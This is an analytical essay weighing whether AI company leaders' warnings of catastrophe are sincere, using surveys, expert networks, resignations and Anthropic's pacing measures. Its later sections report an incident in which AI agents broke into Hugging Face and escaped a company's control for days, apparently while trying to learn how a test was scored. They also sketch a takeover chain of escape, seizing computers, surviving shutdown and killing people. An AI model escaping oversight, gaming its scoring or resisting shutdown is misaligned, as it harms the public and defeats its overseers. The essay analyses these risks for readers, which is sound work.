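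For the first, he cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted higher priority for AI safety research.

That question covers more than extinction, since people could permanently lose control of their future and still be alive. The wording Alexander quotes also sets no deadline. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of eventual disaster may think the chance within ten years is tiny, so the survey doesn't support Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade.

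Respondents' answers also seem to depend on the wording of the question. In the previous round, in 2023, the median answer was 5% when Grace and colleagues asked about AI causing such an outcome. It was 10% when they asked other respondents about the outcome happening because people could not control AI. The second probability should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome.

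Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about its future. About 15% of those invited in 2023 took part. If the rate was the same in 2024, and half of respondents gave a figure of at least 10% but only a quarter of non-respondents would have, the share among everyone invited would be about 29%. That would still be too many worried academics for the companies to have invented the fear as an advertisement.

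But the figures Alexander cites don't show that outsiders are "just as concerned", because he gives no matching survey of company employees. His best-known individual examples are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google for about ten years until 2023.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, is not worried. He argues that systems based on language models will never rival human intelligence, and has compared them to a cat, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by To Vima. Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. It is developing an alternative to language models, so LeCun gains if investors lose confidence in them. But he said much the same before he founded the company, and anyone who counts Amodei's early statements in Amodei's favour should do the same for LeCun.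 The cat comparison is now hard to defend, since METR found that public models can complete some software tasks that take a person more than a day. That weakens LeCun's main reason for not worrying, although a very capable model could still be safe.

For his second argument, Alexander cites a 62-page record of a conversation on October 27, 2013. Amodei, then a Stanford researcher with no job in technology, discussed how to reduce the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. He could hardly have been promoting a company he would co-found eight years later. The record shows that he took the subject seriously, but taking part does not show how likely he thought a disaster was.

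In a 2017 podcast, long before he led an AI company, Amodei said he hoped that organisations building AI could be made to cooperate. He was then working on safety at OpenAI, and that year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as a policy adviser. Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI laboratories might eventually work with an international body to avoid an arms race. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

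This is strong evidence that Amodei's worry is real, but weaker evidence about his motives for the timing and details of the 2026 proposal. He could have believed in the danger since 2013 and still have preferred the version of a slowdown that suited Anthropic.

The third argument is that a company would be foolish to advertise by claiming its product might kill everyone. The evidence is mixed. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reported that the September pledges unsettled some of the companies' customers, who presumably wanted better models soon. But Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when Amodei published his second essay. Investors may have liked the essay, or been relieved that the delay was so short. The rise suggests that a company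 can call for a slowdown without its investors punishing it, though one morning's trading can't show that frightening people helps sell AI. Companies also do foolish things, so even if this kind of advertising would be foolish, that is only weak evidence that nobody tried it.

The first two arguments are enough to reject the theory that AI companies made up the danger. They don't rebut Serazio, Ball or Karpf, whose arguments don't depend on Amodei lying. A sincere warning can still raise a company's share price, rest on a mistaken belief, or come from someone who should not be in charge of the response.

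### Whether the worried experts are independent of one another

Experts who don't depend on the companies for money may still not be independent of one another, and some of those in Alexander's own evidence are closely connected. He lists Paul Christiano among those who left the companies and kept warning. In the 2017 podcast, Amodei said that he and Christiano made up OpenAI's safety team. They had also co-written a paper on AI safety. Alexander also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Alexander and Kokotajlo both helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superhuman AI. Hubinger used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded.

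None of this makes their opinions insincere or wrong. But people who have worked together and read the same books may share a mistake. Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters when averaging estimates. If there are *n* estimates and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent estimates:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 1,580 researchers have a correlation of 0.2, their combined opinion is worth about as much as that of 5 independent researchers. Surveying a million more would add almost nothing, because the equivalent number of independent researchers can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. Nobody knows the real correlation, but even a modest one means the survey's size adds much less evidence than it seems to.

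Agreement within Anthropic adds even less independent evidence that humanity is in danger. Amodei writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. A company that attracts people who care about AI safety will have many employees who worry about AI, whether the risk is large or small. Hubinger and at least two other Anthropic researchers publicly supported Coxon's account. Their support is useful mainly as evidence of what people at the company believe, which was the part of Coxon's claim that outsiders most doubted.

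People may also agree because the evidence is good, as geologists do about the age of the Earth. But outsiders can check the measurements behind the geologists' figure, while no measurement yields a probability of extinction.

### What the warnings cost

Coxon made the clearest sacrifice. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested. Someone who wanted attention could have waited two months and received shares as well. Alexander says Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, though Axios reported no amount. Coxon also left the industry, and so probably gave up many years of high pay.

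Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he retains some financial interest in AI companies. According to paddo, some sceptics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his posts appeared. Paddo thinks the release was arranged, but a sincere campaigner would also plan publicity. Coxon told Axios that he feared Anthropic would compromise safety to keep up with competitors but had not seen it do so, which is a greater limitation on his evidence. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he believes the warning, but not that Anthropic had already acted recklessly.

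OpenAI's decision to delay its share sale is weak evidence about its views on the pace of AI. The delay could also be a costly signal, because a company that spends so much on computers needs investors' money. But state attorneys general were already demanding answers about the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI might have wanted to wait anyway.

Few companies would knowingly accept losing customers, so publishing the essay is evidence about Amodei's sincerity if he expected it to unsettle start-ups that rely on Claude. It isn't evidence if their reaction surprised him, because he wouldn't have chosen to accept that risk.

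A binding commitment would be much better evidence than an essay, since it would still apply when it hurt the company's interests. Anthropic once had one, a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, but later removed it, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This new promise depends on what the company's leaders believe about AI in general, whereas the earlier pledge depended on whether the company could control its own models. A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma might have an honest reason to drop a promise that its rivals had not made, but Anthropic still gave up the commitment that would have been hardest to keep.

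### What had changed by December

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at every leading company | Anthropic had begun working with them, and a White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry |
| Limits on the pace of AI in democratic countries | No US law had set one |
| Coordination with China | The White House had taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents |
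| A 60- to 90-day wait before a new model can help improve the next | Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait |
| Slower development of new models | Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

Anthropic had started to do the one thing it promised in September and had added two measures of its own. How much the evaluators achieve depends on the terms they work under. When METR assessed the company that autumn, Anthropic could refuse METR's requests and remove evidence from METR's report. Evaluators with the same access as an employee should be able to find things that nobody offered to show them, but they will help the public only if they are free to publish what they find.

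The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants the law to require, and it delays research only a little. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does, researchers who keep using the old model during the wait take 14 days to do work that would take a little over nine with the new one, so they lose about five days. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would lose 20 to 30. Anthropic may reasonably be unwilling to accept the longer wait while its rivals accept none, but its shorter voluntary wait is therefore weak evidence of how much it would sacrifice.

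The delay in training could set Anthropic back more. According to Parekh, the company postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. If Anthropic could have started in November, it gave its competitors at least six weeks to catch up. But outsiders never saw the original schedule, and projects slip for many reasons, such as late chip deliveries. The embedded evaluators could settle the question by checking whether the chips and data were ready for a November start.

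Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company for doing too little, thinks this is partly true. In his view, Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious to outsiders.

### From sincerity to the size of the risk

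Suppose Alexander is right about everything and Amodei is undoubtedly sincere. How far this should move a doubter depends on how often people like him become sincerely worried about dangers that turn out to be small. Assume that someone with his background would come to believe the risk of catastrophe is serious with probability 0.8 if it were, and 0.5 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, so a doubter who starts at 10% should move to about 15%. More proof of his sincerity shouldn't move her any further, because the calculation already assumes he is completely sincere.

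She would learn more from evidence about whether people can keep control of AI systems, and some of that evidence comes from outside the companies. METR's investigations largely supported Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, which were the Hugging Face break-in and the faster pace of AI development. But his description of the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" goes further than METR's findings, since about 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack.

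Other findings are more reassuring. METR thought the agents were mostly trying to learn how a test was scored, and it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. The models that took over whole networks in the British government's tests were following instructions to attack.

The break-in shows that a company can lose control of AI agents for days at a time, but not how likely extinction is, because several more things would have to go wrong. For example, the agents might have to escape, gain control of enough computers, survive attempts to shut them down, and find a way to kill people everywhere. If each step has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 41%. Careful people who disagree moderately about each step can therefore reach very different results.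 Hubinger's 10% is within this range, but nobody has measured any of the four probabilities.

Amodei also gave a warning that is easier to check. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That period ends in September 2027. He said "could", so the absence of such an attack would not prove him wrong. But independent testers can build a large simulated network with working defences, have a group of agents attack it, and measure how many machines the agents capture and whether the defenders can recover them.
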